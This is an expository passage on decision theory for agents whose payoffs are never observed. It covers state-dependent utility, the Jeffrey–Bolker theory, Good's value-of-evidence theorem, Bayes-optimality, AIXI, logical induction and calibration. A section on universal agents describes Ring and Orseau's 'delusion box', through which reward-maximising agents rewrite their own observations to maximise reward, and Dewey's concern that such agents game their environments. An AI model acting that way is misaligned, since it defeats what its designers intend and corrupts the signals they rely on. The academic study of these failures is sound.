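The expected utilities are the same as the donor's. This is an example of *state-dependent utility*, where the same consequence is worth different amounts in different states. Perhaps the neighbour believes that people are poorer in the state where A works, so the same help does them more good.

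The trick works for every act, because probability and utility enter the formula only as a product. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general version. If P is the original prior and Q is any other prior that rules out none of the states, then

P(s) · u(x) = Q(s) · [P(s)/Q(s) · u(x)]

For the neighbour, the factors in front of u(x) are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With a prior of only 0.1 that A works, the factors would have to be 7 and 1/3, so someone with that prior could give to A every year and still be coherent. If utilities may depend on the state, a gift to A no longer shows that the giver's probability for A is at least 1/3.

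Evidence would not make the donor and her neighbour choose differently either. Suppose both saw a report that had a 20 per cent chance of appearing if A works and an 80 per cent chance if B works. By Bayes' rule, the donor's probability for A would fall from 0.7 to about 0.37, and the neighbour's from 0.5 to 0.2. The expected utilities of giving to A and to B would be about 0.37 and 0.32 for the donor, and 0.28 and 0.24 for the neighbour, so both would still choose A.

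### Constant acts

Savage proved that an agent's preferences determine its probabilities uniquely, provided that each consequence has the same utility in every state. His theorem therefore doesn't rule the neighbour out. A constant act has the same consequence in every state, but its utility can still vary. For example, help of a certain kind can be equally available in both states and still be worth more in one of them.

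Savage's axiom P3 keeps the ranking of consequences the same across events, and P4 keeps the choice between bets the same across prizes. Neither closes this gap, because the axioms constrain only preferences. The donor and her neighbour have the same preferences, so any axiom that one of them satisfies, the other satisfies too. The neighbour would also give the same answers as the donor when comparing bets on A with bets on coin tosses. An analyst would infer from those answers that the neighbour's probability for A is 0.7, although it is 0.5.

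The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls state-independent utility a convention that the axioms do not imply and that has no consequences for choice. An example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane shows how arbitrary the convention can be. In the example, a ducat is worth $1 if a certain event happens and $2 if it does not. Someone who is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't seems to give the event a probability of 1/2. But the same person would value a ducat paid if the event happens half as much as a ducat paid if it doesn't. An analyst who assumed that a ducat has constant value would therefore infer a probability of 1/3.

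Following Savage's own advice about consequences, one could reply that if help matters more to poorer people, then helping them is a different consequence, and the model should list it separately. Each consequence then has a single utility again, but the donor also has to rank more impossible constant acts, such as one that helps poorer people in the state where they aren't poorer.

### Separating belief from value

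The economist Jacques Drèze proposed a solution for agents who can influence which state occurs. Suppose the donor could raise the probability that A works from 0.7 to 0.8 by sending it free advice, and would do so only under some arrangements. To imitate her, the neighbour would have to divide her probabilities for A and B by 1.4 and 0.6. This gives 0.5 and 0.5 without the advice, but about 0.57 and 0.33 with it, which do not add up to 1. The only factors that work in both cases are 1 and 1, so the neighbour cannot imitate her while holding different probabilities.

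Baccelli proves a general version for any finite number of states. If the agent's influence produces as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, no alternative with state-dependent utility remains. The proof assumes that exerting influence either doesn't lower the agent's utility or always lowers it by the same amount, and that utility depends on the state in the same way for every act. Drèze concluded that an event's subjective probability can be defined precisely only if the agent chooses it. These results don't help the donor, who can't influence which charity works.

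Baccelli also shows that influence is not necessary. Some agents have several priors and judge each act by the prior that makes it look worst. If the donor's priors for A were 0.6 and 0.8, she would judge a gift to A using 0.6 and a gift to B using 0.8. Her probabilities would vary with the act, as they do in Drèze's case, and the same proof would apply. But priors inferred this way may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs. The problem remains unsolved for an agent who maximizes expected utility with one prior.

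The simplest remedy is to ask the donor whether the same help is worth more to her in one state than in the other. Karni and David Schmeidler allow verbal reports as additional data. This abandons the aim of basing probability on choice alone, but that seems reasonable in the donor's case, since she can know her own beliefs without inferring them from her gifts.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that needs neither constant acts nor final consequences, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In this theory, both probability and utility belong to propositions, such as "I give to A" or "I give to A and A works". If X and Y cannot both be true, then

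U(X or Y) = [P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

The utility of a proposition is the utility the agent expects if that proposition is true. The utility of "I give to A" is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, provided the donor's choice isn't evidence about which charity works.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the appeal of this approach with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so the value of the swim depends on further probabilities. Bolker assumes that every proposition can be divided in this way into more specific ones, so every utility is an expectation.

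The Jeffrey–Bolker theory also avoids impossible gambles. Savage's theory requires an agent to rank acts like the one in Broome's example, a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. To rank it, she has to imagine that the coin could affect the weather. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, she keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what and considers only how good it would be if one or another of several propositions were true.

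Besides completeness, transitivity and a continuity condition, Bolker's axioms include two about combining propositions. *Averaging* requires "X or Y" to rank between X and Y if one is better than the other, and equally with both if they are equally good. *Impartiality* applies when the agent tests whether two equally good propositions are equally probable by combining each with a third that is better or worse and checking whether the combinations rank equally. The result must be the same whichever third proposition the agent uses.

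Suppose X, Y and Z are mutually exclusive. X and Y both have utility 1, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, while Z has utility 0 and a probability of 0.2. "X or Z" then has utility 0.5 and "Y or Z" has utility 1/3, which shows that X is more probable than Y. The agent has placed no bet, so nobody has to settle one. We can understand the donor's 0.7 as the weight she gives to A's success when she evaluates a gift to A.

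But her preferences do not fix this weight exactly. Bolker proved that they allow any change of the following form, as long as ad − bc is positive, cU + d is positive for every proposition, and the new probabilities still add up to 1:

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)  and  P′ = P · (cU + d)

If we consider only the possibilities in which the donor gives to A, one permitted change replaces each utility U with 3U/(7 − 4U) and multiplies each probability by (35 − 20U)/21. Success and failure keep their utilities of 1 and 0, but the probability of success and the expected utility of the gift both fall from 0.7 to 0.5. All propositions keep their order because the new utility always rises with the old one.

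Bolker and Jeffrey attribute this looser result to their theory's smaller set of preferences. Savage's agent also ranks impossible gambles, and those rankings provide more data. The Jeffrey–Bolker probabilities are unique only if the agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit.

The main objection to the theory is that it confuses evidence with causes. Broome illustrates this with a prisoners' dilemma between twins who think alike. Each twin gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one acts nastily, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Acting nastily gives a twin more whatever the other does, but acting nicely is evidence that the other will too. If the twins act alike 90 per cent of the time, acting nicely has a utility of 4.5 and acting nastily only 1.6. Broome accepts that this may be a flaw in a theory of decision, but not in a theory of how good it would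 be for a proposition to be true. The objection does not affect the donor as long as her gifts are no evidence of which charity works.

### Demski's case against utility functions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to argue against a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical descriptions of the universe, and its utility is a function of those descriptions that a computer program could calculate to any desired precision.

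In Demski's example, an agent has to press a button on a day of its choice. It gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the complete history of the world day by day can return 10 when it finds a press. But if there is no press, the program searches forever, because no finite number of days rules out a later press. The utility function is therefore not computable, although the preference is easy to understand.

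The agent only needs a probability that it will ever press the button, which it can update each day, so it does not need to calculate this function. It might start with a probability of 1/4 for never pressing, 3/8 for pressing on the first day, 3/16 for the second, and so on. Its expected utility is then 5 at the start, 2 after one day without a press and about −1.4 after two. This agent presses at once, because doing so guarantees 10.

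Demski concludes that an agent can have coherent expectations about utility without deriving them from complete worlds. Complete worlds may not even exist, since every description could leave room for more detail. Utility can also depend on things the agent never observes. The donor can use 0.7, 0.15 and 0.31 without a full account of what happens to everyone the charities serve.

Demski's preferred version replaces Bolker's axioms with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical and logical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Roughly, it requires that no simple betting strategy can exploit the agent's expectations without limit. Demski admits that if delay has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually press it, and its beliefs would still be coherent every day.

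Kosoy was not persuaded. In a review of the essay, she agreed that an agent should not need to know fundamental physics before it can value anything. But she thought the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offered only a hint of a solution, because Demski had not specified the language of the propositions or how observations change their utilities. He had also proved no guarantees about how well such an agent would act. She argued that her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, deals with the problem and keeps a utility function, though with restrictions of its own. (She had separately proposed *instrumental reward functions*, which assign rewards to states that differ in what an agent could later observe.)

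Kosoy also doubted that expectations are easy to compute when the utility function isn't. In her counterexample, coin flips select a computer program, and someone presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can simulate any finite number of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed equals the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute this constant to arbitrary precision. With Demski's utilities, the expected utility is 20 times this constant, minus 10, so it is also uncomputable.

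She questioned whether anyone needs such utility functions, and pointed out that there may be no best policy for them. If pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth −10, waiting one more day to press it is always better, but never pressing it is the worst option. Demski replied that one could aim to keep the loss within a limit instead of looking for a best policy. He added that any standard of success has to be subjective, because no method can always tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever.

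## Bayes-optimal choice without payoff evidence

If any standard of success has to be subjective, the agent's own expected utility is an obvious candidate. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected utility under the agent's prior. This is Savage's criterion applied to a whole series of decisions, and an agent that never observes its payoffs can still meet it.

### Choosing a whole policy

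Let h be a complete history of an agent's actions and observations, and let u(s, h) be the utility of that history if s is the true state. The expected utility of a policy π is then

EU(π) = Σₛ P(s) · Σₕ P(h | s, π) · u(s, h)

where P(h | s, π) is the probability that π produces the history h in state s. Because utility depends on the state as well as the history, two states can produce the same observations and still differ in how good the result is. The agent has to know the function u, but no observation has to reveal its value.

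If there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so at least one of them has the highest expected utility. A randomized policy cannot do better, because its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs. For the donor who receives only thank-you notes, giving to A every year is Bayes-optimal, because she learns nothing from any gift and A is the best choice for a single year.

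An agent that acts forever may have no best policy, as in Kosoy's example of the button that is always worth leaving for one more day. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a very similar example and prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*. Roughly, continuity means that events far enough in the future hardly affect utility. The donor's total meets this condition if she weights each year's good slightly less than the previous year's, by a constant factor.

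### Conditioning and keeping to the plan

A Bayesian agent responds to observations by *conditioning*. It multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the observations in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(s | h) = P(s) · P(h | s) / Σₛ′ P(s′) · P(h | s′)

Here P(h | s) is the probability of the observations in h, given the actions in h. Thank-you notes leave the donor's probability that A works at 0.7. Suppose she can also read a newspaper review, which has a 0.8 probability of praising the charity that works and a 0.2 probability of praising the other one. If the review praises A, her probability that A works rises to about 0.90. If it praises B, her probability falls to about 0.37. The review is evidence about her payoffs even though it doesn't report them.

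A Bayes-optimal agent has no reason to abandon its plan when such evidence arrives. At any date, the expected utility of a policy is a sum over the histories that could have occurred by then:

EU(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · EU(π | h)

The plan's choices after a particular history h affect only that history's term in the sum. If another continuation had a higher expected utility after h, the agent could have raised the whole sum by including it in the original plan, so the plan would not have been optimal. A Bayes-optimal plan therefore remains optimal after every history with positive probability. This property is called *dynamic consistency*, and Wyeth and Hutter report that it also holds for their more general agents.

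The argument relies on the sure-thing principle because it evaluates each history separately. Someone with Allais's preferences favours Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. If he learns before choosing that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, both pairs leave him the same choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. If he considers only what can still happen, he has to choose the same way in both cases and so abandon one of his original preferences.

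### Good's theorem

An agent that will never find out whether more evidence helped has no obvious reason to want it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes an early version of this puzzle by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chances from its jockey's name alone or from everything known about the race. On the view Ayer was criticising, both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, so it is unclear why the bettor should prefer the second.

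The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a theorem: in Savage's theory, free evidence never lowers expected utility. For an act f and a possible result e of an experiment, let

g(f, e) = Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s) · u(f(s))

The term g(f, e) is the part of f's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is e. An agent that chooses without the experiment has to pick one act for all results, so the most it can expect is max_f Σₑ g(f, e). An agent that chooses after seeing the result can pick the best act for each one, so it can expect Σₑ max_f g(f, e). The second number is at least as large as the first because the informed agent could choose the same act for every result.

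The proof does not require the experiment to report a payoff, or the agent to learn later how its choice turned out. The result is older than Good's paper. Savage proved a version in 1954, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Ramsey sketched one on two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

According to *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019), free evidence is worthless exactly when an act that is best under the prior remains best after every possible result. The newspaper review is worthless to the donor because, even if it praises B, her probability for A falls only to 0.37, which is above the 1/3 at which she would switch. Two independent reviews would raise her expected utility from 0.7 to 0.768. There is a 0.22 probability that both praise B, in which case her probability for A falls to about 0.13 and she gives to B. She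 would therefore be wrong to ignore the first review just because it could not change her mind by itself.

The evidence doesn't have to be a definite statement either. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes Paul Graves's generalization to experiences that shift an agent's probabilities without making anything certain. The agent must trust the experience, meaning that if it learned only that its later probability would be 0.9, it would adopt 0.9 now. Suppose the donor expects a conversation with an aid worker to leave her probability for A at 0.9 or 0.3. If she trusts the conversation, the weighted average of the two must equal her current 0.7, so she must give 0.9 a probability of 2/3. At 0.3 she would give to B, with an expected utility of 0.35 instead of 0.3 from A, so the conversation raises her expected utility by about 0.017.

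Ayer had asked why people should use evidence they already have, and one could object that Good explained only why they should collect evidence. Good replied that existing evidence is like a written record, and that looking something up in it is also an observation. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version of Good's result for agents that act step by step. If such an agent considers more of its past observations before it acts, the expected value of its best action cannot fall.

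Skyrms sets out the theorem's conditions and gives examples that violate them. The experiment must not disturb what it tests. Costello violates this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to make sure it is dry. The agent must also expect to condition correctly, unlike a prisoner who believes that a worm in his brain will make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees. Finally, the agent must expect to act on what it learns, unlike a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option.

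Acts must also provide no evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem, a fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would also take a visible $1,000. A player who follows Jeffrey's theory takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million. If the predictor offers him a free look inside, he refuses, because after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and that would be evidence that the closed box is empty. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that information can reduce expected utility in games, where an agent's actions may alter the probabilities of the states. The donor's case meets all these conditions as long as neither her reading nor her gifts affect which charity works or provide evidence about it.

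### What an audit is worth

An audit that reveals which charity works would raise the donor's expected utility from 0.7 to 0.85 a year, because she could always give to that charity. If the audit uses up 3 units of good, she makes up the loss after 3/0.15 = 20 years.

With probability 0.7 the audit only confirms that A works, and the 3 units are lost. With probability 0.3 it gains her 0.5 units a year, which recovers the 3 units in six years. If she gives forever but values each year's good at γ times the same good a year earlier, the expected gains add up to 0.15/(1 − γ). This exceeds 3 only if γ is above 0.95, so a donor who discounts the future by more than 5 per cent a year should never pay for the audit.

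The value of the audit also depends on the donor's prior. If the donor's probability p that A works is at least 1/3, the audit is worth 0.5 × (1 − p) a year. A donor who is 90 per cent confident in A gains only 0.05 a year and would have to give for 60 years to recover the cost. A donor who is certain would pay nothing. Overconfidence is therefore hard to correct even when donors can buy evidence, because the more overconfident they are, the less they expect to gain from it.

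The audit makes a hidden payoff testable, although the donor still receives no payoff signal. (Guarantees of low regret for agents that pay for such tests need further assumptions.)

### Replacing the hidden reward

If there is no audit, the donor could try to turn her problem into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem by rewarding herself with what she expects her gifts to achieve. In general, an agent can replace the hidden reward r(s, h) with its expected value given the history:

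r̂(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) · r(s, h)

The agent can calculate this number from its own actions and observations. For the donor, a gift to A then earns 0.7 whichever charity works. Every policy keeps the same expected utility, because averaging first over the posterior and then over possible histories gives the same result as averaging over the prior.

Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, points out that Bayesian regret does change. The table shows this for one year.

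| | If A works | If B works | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward: best policy for the state | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Hidden reward: always give to A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Replacement: best policy for the state | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Replacement: always give to A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The donor who always gives to A has a Bayesian regret of 0.15 a year with the hidden reward and 0 with the replacement. Kosoy attributes the difference to a change in the benchmark, the person who knows the true state. After the replacement, this person still knows what observations to expect but has to value each gift as if they didn't know which charity works.

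Suppose the donor can buy the audit, she will give for 20 years, and B is the charity that works. Someone who knew that B works would give to it every year and do 10 units of good. Under the replacement, however, the best policy for this state is to avoid the audit and give to A every year, which scores 0.7 × 20 = 14 but does no good. An audit would reveal that B works and lower the best score to 0.5 × 20 − 3 = 7.

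Replacing the hidden reward doesn't change which policy has the lowest Bayesian regret, but it does change the measured loss from ignorance. The true regret of 0.15 a year is exactly the value of the audit, whereas with the replacement the audit appears to have no value. Kosoy concludes that an analysis of regret has to use the hidden reward itself. She adds that the replacement is usually a more complicated function than the original, which can make the problem harder to compute.

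### Objections and replies

Kosoy thinks Bayes-optimality is too weak a criterion because it guarantees nothing in any specific environment, and too strong because finding a Bayes-optimal policy is computationally intractable. The donor's case supports the first objection, since if B is the charity that works, her Bayes-optimal policy does no good however long she follows it.

A subjectivist, who takes probabilities to be an agent's own degrees of belief, can reply that no policy could do better in this respect. Since both states produce the same notes, the donor's gifts cannot depend on which state is true. A schedule that sends all her money to the working charity in one state sends all of it to the wrong one in the other. She has to trade off the two states, and her prior determines how much weight each gets. This reply is convincing when payoffs are hidden, but less so when the agent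 could run an informative experiment, because then some policies do well in both states and a confident prior may still count against them.

Tesfatsion (1976) had already remarked, in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, that Bayesian sequential decisions often require prohibitive amounts of computation and information. A donor who gets a report after each gift has 27 possible policies over two years, 2,187 over three and about 10⁴⁸⁸ over ten. Working backwards from the last year avoids listing them all, but ten years still allow some 60 million possible histories. The difficulty comes from the feedback. If the donor got only identical notes, she would have no new information to plan for and could solve her problem in one line.

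Subjectivists usually reply that Bayes-optimality is a standard for judging decisions and need not be a procedure for making them. Savage did not expect anyone to plan a whole life. But a standard that nobody can reach isn't enough to determine which shortcuts are reasonable. Kosoy hoped to find a requirement somewhat weaker than Bayes-optimality, together with a guarantee somewhat weaker than the usual ones in learning theory.

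The criterion's dependence on the prior is the most serious problem for an agent with hidden payoffs. A donor who starts at 0.1 gives to B every year, and her policy is as Bayes-optimal as that of a donor who starts at 0.7. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) answered critics who wanted to eliminate such judgements. He argued that their substitute rules were either imprecise or valid only in ideal circumstances, so people needed judgement to apply them anyway, and it was better to recognise its role from the start. This shows that some judgement is unavoidable, but not that every judgement is equally good. Subjectivists often add that shared evidence tends to bring people with different priors into agreement, but donors who receive only thank-you notes have no evidence that would do this.

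### Universal agents

A general rule can set the prior instead of leaving the choice to the agent. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer can fully implement, considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. Each additional bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations.

The rule doesn't specify a programming language, and a program that is short in one language can be long in another. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) discusses the same problem for a related measure of intelligence, which critics have called subjective for this reason. The paper suggests that this dependence on language could be useful, since one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a language in which chess is easy to program. But the donor would still need a reason to choose one language over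 another, because a language that makes "B works" easier to express favours B.

Hutter proved that no agent can get more reward than AIXI in one environment without getting less in another. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents with prior knowledge of Earth nevertheless do better there, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI.

AIXI's reward arrives as part of its observations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study a wider class of agents that assign a utility to each history and choose the action with the highest expected total. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent that maximizes a reward signal would use the box to set the signal to its maximum. If it expected an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it would start using the box no later than when it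 became more than 2/3 confident that the box exists. Agents that seek a goal defined by their observations, or that seek correct predictions, would use the box too. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using it, because it learns nothing about the outside world from rewritten observations. According to Hibbard, Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) raised the related concern that reward-maximizing agents will alter their environments to get rewards without achieving what their designers wanted.

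A utility function defined on histories doesn't capture the donor's values either. Ten gifts to A followed by ten identical notes make up the same history in both states, so the function assigns them the same utility in both, although the gifts did much good in one state and none in the other.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) defines utility on a model of the world that the agent learns from its observations. The model includes variables that the agent cannot see, so the agent averages utility over their possible values, given the history. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy.

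In one of Hibbard's examples, the world consists of three on-off variables that change in a regular pattern, except for a 1 per cent chance of a random change at each step. The agent sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it never sees. It can also overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proves that the agent will not overwrite its observations once it has learned the right model, because it would lose track of the third variable and its expected utility would fall. An agent can therefore have a reason to observe the world accurately even when it never observes its utility. In a fully predictable world, it no longer has this reason once it has learned the model.

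Hibbard supports his proposal with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The designer has to describe what the agent should value before the agent has a model, and the description may not match anything in the model it learns. His agent also adopts the single most probable model instead of averaging over all of them. If "A works" and "B works" were two rival models, an agent with the donor's prior would treat "A works" as certain and see no value in an audit. It would value the audit correctly only if both possibilities were hidden variables within one model.

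Wyeth and Hutter return to utilities defined on histories and let AIXI pursue any continuous utility function, with or without rewards. This raises the question of how to interpret programs that stop producing observations, which AIXI has no general way to exclude. One view is that the agent dies at that point. Suppose a safe action yields a reward of 1, and a risky action yields 2 but has an even chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. If the first reward has a weight of 1/2 and each later reward has half the weight of the previous one, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

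On this view, an agent needs utilities for histories that end, and these don't have to be low. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that steps in front of a bullet. It will never observe whether the person it protected survived, but the sacrifice can still have the highest expected utility.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one could instead treat a program that stops producing output as a gap in the agent's knowledge. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation of the history, so the agent has a set of possible priors. They calculate value using the least favourable prior. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives the same result as death without further reward, because in the worst continuation the agent earns nothing more. The method also makes values easier to approximate by computer for some utility functions. But they concede that ignorance alone does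 not justify pessimism.

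## Judging hypotheses by their predictions

Bayes-optimality takes the donor's prior as given, whether she starts at 0.7 or at 0.1. To tell good hypotheses from bad ones, an agent needs feedback. Demski pointed out that an agent without payoff feedback still has observations and can judge each hypothesis by how well it predicts them. Several criteria of rationality rely only on this predictive accuracy. Whether an agent that meets them also chooses well depends on how its utility relates to what it observes.

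### Log loss and the mixture bound

Suppose that before each observation, a forecaster assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The forecaster's *log loss* is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives one bit, and 1/4 gives two bits. The losses over a series of observations sum to −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole series. *Prediction regret* is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of whichever hypothesis on some list turns out to have the lowest total.

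A Bayesian agent predicts with a mixture of hypotheses. If it gives hypothesis k the prior weight wₖ, and hypothesis k gives the series x₁…xₙ the probability μₖ(x₁…xₙ), the agent's own probability for the series is

ν(x₁…xₙ) = Σₖ wₖ · μₖ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ wₖ · μₖ(x₁…xₙ)

The inequality holds because the other terms of the sum cannot be negative. Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses it:

−log₂ ν(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −log₂ μₖ(x₁…xₙ) + log₂(1/wₖ)

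The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis k by at most log₂(1/wₖ), whatever the observations are. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) points out that this constant depends on the hypothesis but not on the number of observations, so the average excess per observation shrinks to zero.

Suppose the donor reads three independent newspaper reviews, each with a 0.8 probability of praising the charity that works, and all three praise B. Under "B works", this series had a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512, which is a log loss of 0.97 bits. The donor gave it a probability of 0.7 × 0.008 + 0.3 × 0.512 = 0.159, which is a log loss of 2.65 bits. The difference is just under 1.7 bits, and her prior weight of 0.3 on "B works" limits it to 1.74 bits however many reviews she reads.

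The bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true, but it is useless for a hypothesis with no prior weight. Under AIXI's rule, which gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, the excess loss is at most n bits. A constant bound can fail when there are too many hypotheses to list. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* shows that the excess loss may then keep growing even with the best prior, though no faster than the logarithm of the number of observations.

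### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result, about forecasts of the entire future. Let P and Q be two probability distributions over infinite series of observations. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. P is *absolutely continuous* relative to Q if every event that has probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. They proved that if P is absolutely continuous relative to Q and the observations come from P, then with probability 1 the total variation distance between P's and Q's forecasts of the future, given the observations so far, tends to zero. Q then *merges* with P. According to *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009), the converse also holds.

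A Bayesian mixture that gives hypothesis k a positive weight wₖ meets this condition for k, because it gives each event at least wₖ times the probability that k does. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) applies the theorem to people who start from different priors. Two donors who start at 0.7 and 0.1 for charity A will both be above 0.99 after ten reviews if eight of them praise A, but a donor who starts at zero will stay at zero.

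Absolute continuity is a strong condition that can fail even when someone's forecasts for the next observation become accurate. Suppose someone considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Their forecast for the next toss will approach 0.6. But they give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.6, which has probability one under the true distribution, so their opinion about the infinite future never merges with the true distribution. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

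The theorem concerns only forecasts of observations. Suppose two donors start at 0.7 and 0.1 and receive nothing but thank-you notes. Their forecasts have already merged, because both are certain that next year's note will be the same as this year's, but they will always disagree about which charity works.

### Calibration

The mixture bound compares a forecaster with a list of hypotheses. *Calibration* compares the forecasts with what happened and needs no such list. A calibrated forecaster who gives rain a 30 per cent chance on many days sees rain on 30 per cent of those days. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, measure the total error as

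Cal = Σₚ |p · nₚ − mₚ|

where nₚ is the number of times the forecaster stated the probability p, and mₚ is the number of those times on which the event happened.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example of a forecaster who predicts a 40 per cent chance of rain on half of the days and 60 per cent on the other half. It rains on 20 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second, so the average calibration error is 0.2.

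Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still bring the average error down to zero in the long run, even if an adversary picks the weather to make the forecasts wrong. Hu and Wu explain why the forecaster has to randomize. An adversary who can predict the forecast could choose a dry day whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50 per cent and a wet day otherwise, which keeps the average error at 0.5 or more. If the forecaster draws the forecast at random, the adversary may know the odds of the draw but not its result.

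Calibrated forecasts need not be informative. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated.

### Logical induction

An agent with limited computing power is also uncertain about mathematics, where proofs take the place of observations. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, sets out the criterion for such agents that Demski preferred to Bolker's axioms. Each day the agent states its probabilities for mathematical and logical claims as prices between 0 and 1. A separate process gradually publishes proven claims. *Traders*, computer programs that run reasonably fast, buy and sell shares in these claims at the agent's prices. A share is worth $1 if its claim is true.

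Many claims are still open each day, so the theory values a trader's shares in every scenario consistent with the proofs published so far. A trader *exploits* the agent if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The agent satisfies the criterion if no trader exploits it. Any systematic error that a fast program could detect would let some trader exploit the agent. If the agent satisfies the criterion, its probabilities therefore converge, those of provable claims approach 1, and its forecasts become calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, though it is far too slow to use.

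This way of valuing shares constrains the prices of bets that nobody ever settles. Suppose it is proven that exactly one of the two charities works, and an agent prices "A works" at 0.7 and "B works" at 0.4. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.10 and will owe $1 in every remaining scenario. The trader can exploit the agent by repeating this daily, even though nobody ever finds out which charity works. The two prices must therefore approach a total of 1. But no trader can exploit a steady price of 0.7 or 0.1 for A, because a trader who keeps buying "A works" has unlimited losses in the scenario where B works.

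### From good forecasts to good choices

A forecast is useful to an agent if the agent's utility depends in a known way on what the forecast is about. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter considers an agent that picks an action and then suffers a loss determined by that action and the next observation. The agent predicts with a Bayesian mixture that gives the true distribution some weight. If an agent that knows the true distribution has a finite total loss, so does the Bayesian agent. If the informed agent's total loss grows without limit, the ratio between the two losses approaches 1. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter shows that no other predictor can have a significantly better bound.

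Kleinberg and colleagues consider a forecaster who does not know who will use the forecasts or what the users want. Each user's utility lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the user's action and on whether the event happens. The user takes the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct. They compare this user with one who acts every day on the event's overall frequency, and prove that the first user falls short by at most 4 · Cal in total, so calibrated forecasts keep the shortfall small for every user. If the event happens with frequency q on the days when the forecaster says p, acting on p loses at most 4 · |p − q| a day on average, and adding up these losses gives the bound.

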